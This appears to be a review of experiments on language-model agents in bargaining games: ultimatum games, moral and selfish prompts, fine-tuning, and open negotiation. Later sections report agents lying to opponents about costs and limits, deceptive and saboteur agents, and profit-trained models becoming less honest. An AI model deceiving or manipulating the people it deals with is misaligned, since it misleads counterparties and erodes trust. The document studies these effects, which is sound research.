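| Instruction to both agents | Agreement rate | Joint payoff per game | Average per agent |
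|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 100% | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| Self-interested, opponent's model unknown | 41.9% | $8.38 | $4.19 |
| Self-interested, opponent's model known | 48.5% | $9.70 | $4.85 |

The last column averages over proposers and responders, who may have earned very different amounts. But even if the self-interested proposers had kept the full $20 in every deal, they would have averaged $9.70, less than the $10 that fair proposers made. So when both sides had the self-interested instruction, both did worse than their fair counterparts.

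Two players who cared only about money would have avoided this result. The proposer would offer $1, the responder would accept, and together they would collect the same $20 as the fair pair. At least one side must therefore have made a mistake. Agents that did not know their opponent's model made many offers of $0 or $1. A self-interested responder loses nothing by refusing $0, so in those games the proposer asked for too much, but a responder that refused $5 gave up money and so failed to follow its instruction. Amangeldi and colleagues do not report acceptance rates by size of offer, so it is unclear how often each mistake happened.

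Under the same self-interested prompt, Anthropic's models often offered $10, an even split, while those from OpenAI and xAI offered about $5 on average. Some of the deals in the self-interested condition therefore probably came from a proposer's default generosity. Identifying the opponent's model also changed some offers. GPT-5.1 sometimes offered $0 to an unidentified opponent but always offered $10 to an identified one. The students could not afford to run every pairing, so part of the difference between the two conditions may come from which models were paired.

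The students describe only pairs of agents with the same instruction, so a principal with only one agent has to guess how it would do against an agent with the other instruction. It seems fairly safe to guess that a self-interested responder with a single chance to accept $10 should take it, so a fair proposer facing one would probably earn close to $10, more than the self-interested proposers could have averaged. Nobody can tell from these games what a self-interested proposer would earn from a fair responder, the case in which a moral agent might be exploited.

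### Squaring the payoffs

Any accepted division of the $20 adds up to the same total, so splitting it evenly doesn't reduce the players' combined payoff. The students changed this in a second version of the game, in which each player received the square of its share in points. An accepted offer of $X gives the proposer (20 − X)² points and the responder X². The students call these payoffs exponential, but they are quadratic.

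| Offer | Proposer's points | Responder's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| $9 | 121 | 81 | 202 |
| $5 | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| $1 | 361 | 1 | 362 |
| $0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| $20 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

An equal split now gives the smallest total of any accepted division. If an offer is d dollars above or below $10, the total is 200 + 2d². If one player gets everything, d is 10 and the total is 400, twice that of an equal split. The prompt included the totals for offers of $10 and $5 as examples, so the agents did not have to work this out.

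Agents told to be fair mostly kept splitting the points equally and agreed in over 97% of games, while agents told to be self-interested agreed in under 1%. Fair pairs therefore averaged at least 194 points between them, and self-interested pairs averaged fewer than four.

That second figure is suspiciously low. A proposer that offers $1 gives up only 39 of its possible 400 points and leaves the responder with one point instead of none, which a self-interested responder should accept. Competent self-interested agents would have earned 362 points per game, far more than the fair pairs made. The students report that the collapse happened with every model, including those that had freely offered half in the first version. Offers became more extreme, and a proposer that demands everything gives the responder no reason to agree. Still, an acceptance rate below 1% is so strange for agents told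 to pursue their own gain that someone should check the code and repeat the experiment before drawing strong conclusions from it.

Amangeldi and colleagues also criticise the agents for failing to find mutually beneficial arrangements, but this game had none, because one player can gain only if the other loses. Any division other than $10 each leaves one player with less than $10, and so with fewer than 100 points. In the earlier example, a trade made both the landlord and the tenant better off, so splitting every issue down the middle was a mistake. An agent that offers $10 in this game may care more about equality than about the total.

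Both players could gain from the larger total only if they had some way to share it. If points were transferable, one player could take all 400 and give 200 to the other, leaving each with twice what they get from an equal split, but the rules did not allow this. A coin flip for the whole amount would give each player 200 points on average, but there was no coin that both could see. A proposer could choose at random between offering $0 and $20, but a responder that received $0 could not tell an unlucky flip from greed and would probably refuse.

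Even a fair coin would not suit every principal. Suppose the value a principal places on points is their square root. A certain 100 points is then worth 10, and an even chance of 400 or nothing is worth half of 20, which is also 10, so the principal would be indifferent. Anyone more cautious would prefer the equal split.

The proposer could double the total without needing the responder's trust by offering all $20, which a responder that wanted points would accept. The proposer would get nothing in that game, but two agents that always made this offer and played each role equally often would average 200 points each instead of 100. Selfless agents waste money when the total is fixed, but they might do very well here if they accepted such offers.

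Whether the fair agents were rigid depends on their prompt, which asked for both fairness and positive-sum outcomes. These aims now conflicted. An equal split is still a sensible choice, because small departures from it add almost nothing to the total. An offer of $9 adds two points to the total but creates a 40-point gap between the players, and an offer of $5 adds 50 points but creates a 200-point gap. By the standard used so far, an agent is rigid if it fails to change when a change would serve its own aims. The equal split is therefore rigid for an agent that puts the total first but not for one that puts fairness first, and the prompt does not rank the two aims.

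The agents' offers hardly changed when an equal split went from losing nothing to losing half the possible total, which counts slightly against them. They may have weighed that loss and accepted it, or they may have offered $10 because a prompt about fairness suggests an even split whatever the payoffs are. Letting the players transfer points after the deal would separate these explanations. An agent that understood the game would then propose that one player take everything and afterwards share the 400 points equally, which is just as fair and gives both players twice as much. An agent that still offered $10 would be rigid even by its own standard of fairness.

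## Whether agents carry out the instruction they are given

The Harvard agents offered $10 regardless of the payoffs. They may have been following their fairness prompt, or the models may offer $10 without one. In the games of Yadav and colleagues, greedy proposers settled below their target, so a model may also fail to behave as prompted. Suppose a model offers $5 out of $10 by default, still offers $5 with a fairness prompt, and offers $4.50 with a selfish one. A researcher who compares the two prompts finds a gap of 50 cents and may conclude that fairness costs the proposer little, but the gap is small mostly because the selfish prompt barely changed the model's offer.

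### What models offer without an instruction

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, measured default behaviour in the single-offer ultimatum game. They asked each of six models how much it would propose, or what share it would accept, when the sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. They repeated each version of the question 50 times per model. The prompts mentioned neither fairness nor gain.

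| Model | Average offer | Smallest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 (large) | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 (small) | 68% | 36% |

GPT-5 mini behaved almost like the selfish player of economic theory, while Mistral and the small Llama gave away more than half. An instruction to split evenly would therefore make GPT-5 mini far more generous and the small Llama less generous.

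These averages also don't show how much a single model's offers could vary between situations. Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew, although Gemma offered a larger one and GPT-5 mini's share hardly changed. Four offered more to a human than to another AI. Most strikingly, by Araujo and Uhlig's estimate, the large Llama offered another AI about 92% of $10 when it played for itself, but advised a person in the same position to offer about 20%. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and the small Llama also advised users to offer less than they offered when playing for themselves.

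In the experiments by Yadav and colleagues and by the Harvard students, the agents played for themselves, and a language model has no use for $10. Agents may be less generous in such games when they are spending a principal's money.

Araujo and Uhlig also asked the models for reasons, and the generous models mostly described a large offer as a way to avoid refusal. Mistral advised a person dividing $10 with an AI to keep $1 and offer $9. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations are unreliable evidence of how a model reached its answer. But if the explanations are roughly right, much of the generosity is poor strategy, and a self-interested instruction wouldn't change it, because an agent that expects any offer below $9 to fail will offer $9 for selfish reasons too.

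The two economists suspect that this habit comes from developers' training models to be helpful and polite, but they did not test this by comparing models before and after that training. Some models lack the habit when given no special prompt. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* that GPT-4o chose an equal split over an unequal one 96% of the time, while o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models built for step-by-step reasoning, almost never did.

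### Money left on the table

The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, which published Araujo and Uhlig's paper, concludes in its summary that overly generous models are poor choices for businesses trying to maximise profit. The paper's estimates of lost payoff support a broader criticism, because many of the losses come from offering too little.

Araujo and Uhlig compare what a proposer earns with the most it could have earned, which is the whole sum minus the smallest share the responder would accept. For human responders, they assume this share is 25%. A proposer with $10 could then keep $7.50, so one that offers $5 gives up a third of its possible payoff. One that offers $2 gives up all of it, because the responder refuses. For AI responders, they use the average minimum that the same model had named as a responder.

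| Model | For itself, against AI | For itself, against a human | Advising, against AI | Advising, against a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | – | – | 100% | 31% |
| Gemma | 65% | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 60% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama (large) | 96% | 97% | 50% | 83% |
| Mistral | 11% | 65% | 45% | 58% |

The table leaves out cases where Araujo and Uhlig give no separate figures for human and AI responders. In most of the cases it includes, proposers lost more against humans than against AIs. The large Llama, playing for itself against another AI, lost nearly everything because its offers were far too generous. When Gemma advised a person playing against another person, it recommended offers close to zero, which lost the proposer everything. DeepSeek advised people to offer an AI about 10%, which is less than DeepSeek would have accepted in the AI's place.

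The assumption about humans also exaggerates how much proposers lose by making low offers. *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) uses a human benchmark in which 81% of responders accepted 20% of the money. A proposer who offered those people 20% would have kept about 65% of the money on average, but Araujo and Uhlig's method counts every such offer as a total loss. GPT-5 mini, which offered humans about 18% when it played for itself, probably did better than its 60% loss suggests.

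### Concessions from agents told to make money

Agents can still make concessions when explicitly instructed to pursue gain. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* instructed agents built on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024, to "make as much money as possible" and never to propose a trade at a loss.

Three players each began with ten chips of every colour in the game. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. If one player valued a blue chip at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, both could gain by trading it for green chips. After 216 people had played, the researchers replayed the same starting positions with groups of language-model agents and groups of Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agent, a program written for this game, assigns a probability to every set of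 values the other players might have, rules out sets that conflict with each acceptance or refusal, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

The figures below are for the game with three colours.

| Players | Share of the best possible joint gain | Proposer's gain per accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
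| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

The last two columns cover accepted trades only. GPT-4o proposers gained about a third as much per accepted trade as human proposers did, yet the joint gain of GPT-4o groups was as large as that of human groups. Every group contained only one kind of player, so whatever one GPT-4o agent conceded went to another. The Bayesian agents also benefited from trading only with their own copies, because they assume that other players accept any profitable trade. That is true of their copies but might not be true of people.

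In the two-colour game, Gemini's accepted proposals lost the proposer an average of about 30 cents, which plainly violated the prompt. Some of the losses may reflect bad arithmetic rather than generosity, because the prompt showed an agent that received an offer how much the trade would change its wealth, while a proposer had to work this out for itself. The researchers also had the model generate several possible trades and then choose among them, but this made little difference to the joint gain.

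### Personality prompts change offers more than acceptances

Ferraz and colleagues tested how agents play the ultimatum game when the prompt describes their character. The descriptions covered five levels of the "dark factor" of personality, a psychological measure of how far someone puts their own interests first at other people's expense. The prompt for the lowest level read, "You prioritize fairness and cooperation over personal gain," and the one for the highest read, "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests."

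A proposer could split €40 evenly or keep €32 of it, and a responder had to accept or refuse an offer of €8. Ferraz and colleagues collected over 400,000 decisions from 17 open models and compared them with those of 4,166 people whose personalities other researchers had measured by questionnaire.

Proposers followed their descriptions. The share of even splits fell from 91% at the lowest level to 42% at the middle one and 17% at the highest. Among people it fell less steeply, from 90% to 34%. The share fell in all 17 models, though across all levels one small Gemma model offered an even split only 2% of the time and one small DeepSeek model 94%.

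Responders changed much less, and not in one direction. They accepted the €8 in 69% of cases at the lowest level, 92% at the middle and 75% at the highest. The personality level accounted for 37% of the variation in offers but only 4% in acceptances, which depended far more on the model. Five models accepted every offer at every level.

This is harder to compare with human behavior because Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves about the human responders. They write in the introduction that people with darker personalities accept unfair offers more often, but they report in the results that these people accept much less often, with acceptance falling 76 percentage points from the lowest level of dark personality to the highest. If the results section is right, the models failed to reproduce a very large human effect.

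Ferraz and colleagues think personality had little room to affect the responders' choice, since €8 is plainly more than nothing. They also suggest that safety training may make models resist the most selfish descriptions. A simpler explanation for some of the pattern is that the descriptions do not settle what a responder should do. An agent that values fairness might refuse €8, but one that values cooperation and avoids harm might accept it. The highest level also mentions taking satisfaction in others' suffering, and a spiteful responder can deprive the proposer of €32 by giving up €8, so an agent that refuses a quarter of the time may be following its prompt.

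In a second test that fits this reading, Ferraz and colleagues gave five of the models descriptions that spelled out the consequences. They told the fair responder that it felt compelled to answer unfair treatment "even if it costs you", and the ruthless one that €8 was better than nothing. The average correlation between selfishness and acceptance went from −0.29 to +0.46, so the fairer agents now refused more often. The researchers also told every responder that this was its only chance to punish greed, so it is impossible to say how much of the change came from the descriptions alone. Still, a principal who wants an agent to turn down bad offers should probably tell it to do so rather than to be a fair person.

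Reading an agent's explanations would not reveal the problem. The share of explanations containing the word "fairness" fell from 89% at the lowest level to 9% at the highest. Responders' language changed along with proposers', but their acceptances did not change to match. Ferraz and colleagues see a gap between the model's reasoning and its behaviour, but their prompt asked for the decision before the justification. The text they analysed therefore shows that the model can write in character, but it could not have influenced the choice.

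They also ran a small test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, with 200 decisions per model in each role. As proposers, both models always split evenly at the two lowest levels and never at the other three. Agents at the middle level, which describes someone who balances self-interest with the interests of others, kept €32 every time. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted €8 at every level. Giving it the fairness prompt would therefore cost a principal money on offers without gaining any from refusals. Yadav and colleagues' fair Claude responders refused repeatedly, but they had five rounds in which a refusal could bring a better offer.

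Proposers earned less by splitting evenly with these responders. With 80% of responders accepting, a proposer who tried to keep €32 averaged €25.60, while one who split evenly always reached agreement and earned €20. Responders also earned less by being fair, averaging €5.51 at the lowest level and €7.33 at the middle one. The offer was fixed at €8 before they replied, so refusing could not improve it. This is the situation in which the theory gives a fair-minded responder no advantage.

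### Moral choices that always cost something

An agent may also abandon its moral instructions when following them would lower its payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tests this with MoralSim, which uses two social dilemmas, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the public goods game, players pay into a fund that grows and is then shared equally, so the group does best if everyone pays, but each player does best by paying nothing. Neither game involves bargaining, because no player makes an offer that another can refuse.

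The moral pressure came from a story, and the agents had no explicit goal. In one version, the agent runs a company that can win customers from a rival by training its model on private user data. Across nine models, the share of morally aligned actions ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3 to 76.3% for GPT-4o mini. All nine cooperated more in games with a moral story than in the same games without one, but the increase was 8 percentage points for Qwen-3 and 48 for GPT-4o.

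The more moral models also earned less because, under the games' rules, cooperating pays less in a given round whatever the other player does. The payoff score that Backmann and colleagues use is therefore close to 100% minus the morality score. In bargaining, unlike in these games, refusing on moral grounds can sometimes bring in more money. The finding that carries over to bargaining is that the same moral cue can greatly change one model's behaviour and barely affect another's.

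### Training instead of prompting

If prompts are unreliable, a developer can try to build in the motive by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on examples. Lu and colleagues first tried prompts on GPT-4o, describing the agent either as purely self-interested or as balancing self-interest with a Kantian concern. With both prompts, the model remained highly cooperative across three games and responded little to changes in the payoffs. They then trained two versions of the model, each on 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first.

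They calculated the right answers for the self-interested version from this utility function:

U = Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ)·π(ζ)

Here ζ is one complete sequence of moves, and π(ζ) is the agent's own payoff from it. The agent's strategy, x, covers what it would do in either role, and ŷ is what it believes the other player's strategy to be. The term η(x, ŷ, ζ) is the probability of ζ if the players follow those strategies. Multiplying each sequence's payoff by its probability and adding up the results gives the agent's expected payoff.

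The moral version has a second part:

U = (1 − κ)·Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ)·π(ζ) + κ·Σ η(x, x, ζ)·π(ζ)

The second sum replaces ŷ with x, so it measures what the agent would earn if the other player followed the agent's strategy. This is an economic version of Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. Its weight, κ, can range from zero to just below one, and Lu and colleagues set it at 0.5.

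Kantian morality in this sense differs from a preference for equal shares. In the ultimatum game, an even split gives each player 50 points. An uneven split gives the proposer 80 and the responder 20, but if the responder refuses it, both get 10. Each player is equally likely to have either role. If everyone proposes the uneven split and everyone accepts, an agent averages 50 points over the two roles, the same as if everyone split evenly. If everyone proposes it and everyone refuses, the average is 10. The Kantian part of the formula therefore favours accepting any offer but gives no reason to propose an even one. A Kantian proposer, like a selfish one, should ask for 80 when it expects acceptance more than 57% of the time. Human responders accepted the 20-point offer 88% of the time.

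Both trained agents proposed the even split every time, compared with 96% of the time for the original GPT-4o and 51% for people. Their stated beliefs explain the choice, because the even split is more profitable for an agent that expects uneven offers to be refused often. The self-interested agent expected responders to accept 41% of uneven offers and the Kantian agent expected 47%, while people actually accepted 91%.

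The agents' decisions about which offers to accept are harder to defend. An agent of either type should accept every offer in the table below, because each is worth more than the 10 points it would get by refusing.

| Offer to responder | People | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 35 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 30 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 66% |
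| 25 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 15 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

If each responder received one offer of every size, the original GPT-4o would average about 27 points per offer, the self-interested agent 23 and the Kantian agent between 20 and 21. As a responder, the original GPT-4o was therefore closer to both theories than either trained agent was.

The training worked in the prisoner's dilemma, the game it used. When the first player cooperated, the self-interested agent never cooperated in return, while the Kantian agent did so 89% of the time. In the ultimatum game, the same training left the two agents' offers identical and made both reject money they would have accepted if they had followed their own utility functions. Training did make the agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* harder bargainers, but they had trained on bargaining itself.

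## Prosocial, ruthless and deceptive agents in open negotiation

In the ultimatum game, an agent's motives show only in what it offers and what it accepts. Agents that can talk to each other can also find out what the other side wants, build goodwill, bluff and lie.

Suppose two agents are dividing a book and two hats. Ann's agent values the book at 6 points and each hat at 2. Bob's agent has no use for the book and values each hat at 5. Ann's agent asks for the book and one hat, which would give it 8 points and leave Bob's with 5. Bob's agent pretends to want the book, then gives it up in exchange for both hats. Bob's agent gets 10 points and Ann's gets 6. Ann's agent loses 2 points because of the lie, but the total rises from 13 to 16. Bob's agent could have asked for the second hat honestly, but a self-interested opponent would have had no reason to hand it over.

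### Moving first and moving second

In October 2023, Elias, Liu and Wang tested GPT-4 agents on Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players split a few items that they value differently. They wrote their short report, *Emergent Deception from Semi-Cooperative Negotiations*, for a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, and it was not peer reviewed.

Prosocial agents had instructions to look for a fair compromise, and Machiavellian agents had instructions to maximise their own reward by any means possible. Deceptive agents had permission to misrepresent what the items were worth to them. Each faced a baseline agent with none of those instructions, so the study compares moral and selfish prompts with something close to the model's default behaviour, a comparison missing from most of the ultimatum-game studies. The last two columns below are averages calculated from the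 published rewards.

| Agent's instruction | Reward moving first | Reward moving second | Average of both | Baseline opponent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Prosocial | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Machiavellian | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Deceptive | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The Machiavellian agent earned more than the prosocial one when it moved first and less when it moved second. Elias and colleagues think the first player has an advantage because the last turn works like an ultimatum game. If the first player also makes the final proposal, the reversal would fit the theory's predictions for proposers and responders. A Machiavellian agent that moved second may also have lost deals by demanding too much, but Elias and colleagues don't report agreement rates for these pairings.

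Elias and colleagues conclude that Machiavellian and deceptive agents earn more, especially when they move first, but the Machiavellian agent earns more only when it moves first. A principal whose agent is equally likely to move first or second would have lost 0.01 by making it prosocial and gained nothing by making it Machiavellian.

Joint welfare varied little between pairings. It was 0.54 for two baseline agents, 0.51 or 0.54 when one agent was prosocial, and 0.52 or 0.53 when one was Machiavellian. Pairs with a deceptive agent did best, at 0.56 and 0.59. This could happen if feigned interest sometimes leads to a better trade, as it did with the hats. The welfare figures are hard to interpret, however, because the report defines welfare as the sum of both rewards divided by the largest possible total, yet the two baseline rewards add up to 1.10. The published figures are closer to the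 average of the two rewards than to their sum.

The report gives neither the number of games nor any margin of error, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. Even the reversal between seats needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

The MIT competition is much larger and better documented. Counting a preliminary round, 278 people wrote prompts, and their agents held 180,098 negotiations. The final round had 197 agents and 115,836 negotiations, which is the figure rounded to 120,000 earlier. In every exercise, each pair of agents met twice and swapped roles, so no agent benefited from facing easier opponents.

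Every participant's agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Participants first tested their prompts in practice negotiations over a used lamp. Their agents then negotiated over a table in the preliminary round, and over a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract in the final. The two contracts covered several issues, so the agents could trade concessions. An impasse was worth nothing in the price negotiations and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contract negotiations.

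Vaccaro and colleagues began every system prompt by telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation. In pilot tests, this made agents follow the participants' instructions more closely. The results should therefore depend less on the model's default behaviour.

The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs, and dominance meant being assertive and advocating for one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect).

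The table shows how an agent's payoff changed with 50 extra points of warmth, calculated from the published regressions, which hold dominance constant.

| Negotiation | Agreement rate | Average payoff | Change over all negotiations | Change in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | $37.34 | +$6 | −$6 |
| Chair | 68% | $27.64 | +$3 | −$1 |
| Employment | 69% | 1,634 points | +112 points | −33 points |
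| Rental | 63% | 1,900 points | +226 points | −90 points |

All the changes are statistically significant except the $1 loss on completed chair deals. Warm agents settled for slightly worse terms but reached agreement more often, and the second effect was larger.

In the rental negotiation, an agent that reached a deal got about 2,700 points on average, around 2,200 more than it got from an impasse. An agent that gave up 90 points in every completed deal would make up the loss if doing so raised its agreement rate by about three percentage points.

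This advantage depends on how often agents fail to agree. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, five newer models haggled over groceries, and at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal under every condition. The task was simpler than negotiating a rental contract, but if opponents nearly always agree, a warm agent would have few impasses to prevent and might just get worse terms.

Warm agents also created more joint value in the contract negotiations, but again only because they completed more deals. In the rental talks, 50 extra points of warmth were associated with about 520 more joint points across all negotiations. Among completed deals, joint value did not differ reliably, at roughly 5,500 points whether the agent was warm or cold. So although warm agents asked more questions, there is no sign that they found better trades. The opponent's satisfaction also rose with warmth, mainly because agents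 were much happier with a deal than with an impasse.

Dominance helped most in the chair negotiation, where agents that scored 50 points higher on dominance earned $3 more overall and $4 more per completed deal. In the other three exercises, it had no reliable effect on the overall payoff. The creator of one extreme agent, "The Art of the Deal", had told it that only winning mattered. According to MIT Sloan, other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value.

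The effects are modest in any single negotiation. Together, the two scores explained at most 1% of the variation in payoffs, and the rest came from the opponent, chance and everything else in the prompts. The effects matter more for an agent's average over hundreds of negotiations. In the rental talks, the gain from 50 extra points of warmth was about as large as the typical difference between two agents' averages.

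Participants didn't seem to notice that warmth helped their agents. Among the 157 people who submitted prompts in both rounds, agents became colder and more dominant on average after the first round's feedback.

### A warm manner without a moral aim

The warmth score does not distinguish fair agents from selfish ones like "Therapist 2.0", and a prompt that calmly insisted on an equal split could score high on dominance. The competition is good evidence that cold, ruthless prompts cause impasses among agents like these, but nobody recorded which prompts were moral.

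The evidence on warmth is also correlational. Participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who thought about rapport may have written better prompts in other ways. For example, the agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations was instructed to analyse its goals, its limits and the other side's priorities before making an offer, and to keep that analysis hidden. Its opponents were the second most satisfied in the competition. A researcher who looked only at the agent's manner could attribute to warmth what was due to careful preparation.

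Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), two members of the MIT team, have since proposed a way to separate these causes in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*. Researchers would set each agent's warmth and dominance themselves, for example at 50 out of 100 each, and vary the numbers in small steps. They would pair every combination with every other and use ratings and transcripts to check that the agents behaved as intended. The design would show whether warmth works equally well against warm and cold opponents, and whether an agent should begin warmly and become firm later.

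The paper contributes a method and reports no new experiment. Vaccaro and Curhan treat the best combination as an open question, partly because findings on human negotiators conflict. One study they review found that communicating warmly in a price negotiation led to worse economic results, while another found that displays of positive emotion helped people close deals and win concessions. In a third, agreeable people were at a disadvantage when haggling over a fixed sum, but not when the two sides could find trades that benefited both.

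In one of these human studies, expressing anger won concessions only from opponents who had poor alternatives. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan likewise expects an agent's warmth to matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay at the table however badly the other treats it. A large buyer dealing with a supplier that depends on it might therefore lose little by using a cold agent.

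Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge that raising an agent's assigned warmth from 60 to 70 may not change its behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and that different models may act differently when given the same number.

Their experiment would leave out the moral aim even if it were run perfectly. To include it, a researcher could give some agents a fair target and others a selfish one, then tell half of each group to be warm and half to be cold. If the warm selfish agents earned as much as the warm fair ones, the benefit would come from warmth. If the cold fair agents also reached more deals than the cold selfish ones, the fair target would be helping as well.

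### Greedy and hostile agents in a group

Selfish instructions can do wider damage when more than two parties have to agree. In an early experiment by Sahar Abdelnabi and four colleagues, summarised in *LLM-Deliberation* (Abdelnabi, 2024), six agents discussed a project such as an airport or a solar power plant and had to settle five issues, such as its location and funding. There were 720 possible deals. Each agent had its own secret score for every option and a minimum score below which it should refuse a deal.

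A deal needed the support of at least five of the six agents, including the one that proposed the project and the one that provided its budget. Any one of the other four could be outvoted if the remaining five all agreed. A greedy agent in one of those four roles therefore had no veto, although losing its support left the others with less room to compromise.

The researchers made some agents cooperative and others greedy, and told a third set to sabotage the negotiation. The prompts described these incentives without saying which deals to propose. Greedy agents proposed deals that scored higher for themselves, and saboteurs proposed deals that scored lower for the group. Saboteurs with a particular target proposed deals that hurt that agent. Groups that included greedy agents or saboteurs reached agreement less often, and their cooperative members also behaved differently. Abdelnabi gives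 no agreement rates in the summary.

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), which revisited the experiment, includes a cooperative prompt that instructs the agent to make a proposal balancing its own score with the interests of others. The prompt also describes agreement as very important "as long as your minimum score is met". It therefore combines concern for others with a firm limit, as dual concern theory recommends for people.

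These results are from GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5, which often went below its own minimum score, apparently because of poor arithmetic. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed early on that a sentence or two about incentives could change what an agent proposed, and that one agent's instructions could affect a whole group.

### What lying earns

An honest agent gives up whatever it could have gained by lying. How much it gives up depends on whether honesty only rules out lies or also requires the agent to share its private information. In one of the negotiations from *Used Car Salesbots?*, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 could sell a loaf of bread elsewhere for $1.32, and the buyer could get one elsewhere for $2.64. Neither knew the other's limit. The seller said that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time" and later that it could not go below $2.30. They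 agreed on $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the joint surplus.

A seller that was not allowed to lie could still have asked for $2.30 and said nothing about its costs. If it had also been required to disclose its limit, a self-interested buyer could have offered little more than $1.32, and the seller might have lost almost a dollar. A principal who tells an agent to "be honest" should therefore specify whether it may keep secrets.

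The study scored agents' honesty on a five-point scale: 0 for outright lies, 1 for misleading claims, 2 for withholding information without misleading anyone, 3 for being fairly transparent and 4 for being helpful even against the agent's own interest. GPT-5.2 assigned the scores and could see both agents' limits. It also rated, from 0 to 4, how much the less informed agent believed what it was told.

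In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some negotiations, one agent knew both agents' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range in which its opponent's lay. Theory predicts that the informed agent will take most of the surplus.

| Model | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's share | Honesty when informed (seller, buyer) |
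|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.09, 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.04, 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.20, 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.13, 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.25, 1.23 |

All five models misled their opponents when they had the better information, but got less than half the surplus. Their opponents were somewhat credulous, with average scores between 2.25 and 2.69, but still got the better deal.

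The researchers suggest that the informed agent's false claims were not convincing enough to move the price, while the other agent's opening offer contained no claim to doubt. A simpler explanation may be that an uninformed agent can open with a more extreme demand because it doesn't know the demand is impossible. If both sides then make similar concessions, they will end up closer to its target. In the bread example, the seller did not know the buyer's limit and opened at $3.20. If it had known, it would have had no reason to ask for more than $2.64. Nobody has tested this explanation.

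Knowing more can also help an agent. When Elias and colleagues told one GPT-4 agent how much its opponent valued each item, it averaged 0.71 and its opponent 0.36. They document this test no better than the rest of their report.

These results don't show how much an agent would lose by being honest, because no agent in *Used Car Salesbots?* was instructed to be honest. Comparing the models doesn't show this either, because each model bargained only with itself. As long as nearly all negotiations ended in a deal, a model's average over both roles had to be close to half the surplus. Opus was the least honest of the five and earned about as much as the others, but it would have done so even if its lies had greatly helped one role at the other's expense.

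### Training for profit

The fine-tuning experiments come closer to a test, since they trained only one of the two agents. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding it for its share of the surplus and giving it nothing for an impasse. They used two training methods, GRPO and CISPO, and CISPO had the stronger effect on sellers. The figures below are for a trained seller that knew both limits and an untrained buyer that did not know both.

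| Change after training | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Price in completed deals, as a share of the surplus | +35 points | +47 points |
| Agreement rate | −13 points | −28 points |
| Seller's honesty (0–4 scale) | −0.44 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller's average price was higher than what the buyer would have paid elsewhere, so it took more than the whole surplus, and buyers who agreed lost money on average. But it also lost more deals, and the study reports that its overall payoff rose less than the GRPO seller's. The size of that difference is uncertain because the reported payoffs don't quite match the reported agreement rates.

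Buyers trained with GRPO improved their own payoff by 34 points of the surplus when only they knew both limits, and their honesty fell by 0.35. Training changed their offers as well as their messages, and the offers may account for most of the gain, so the 34 points don't measure how much a buyer loses by being honest.

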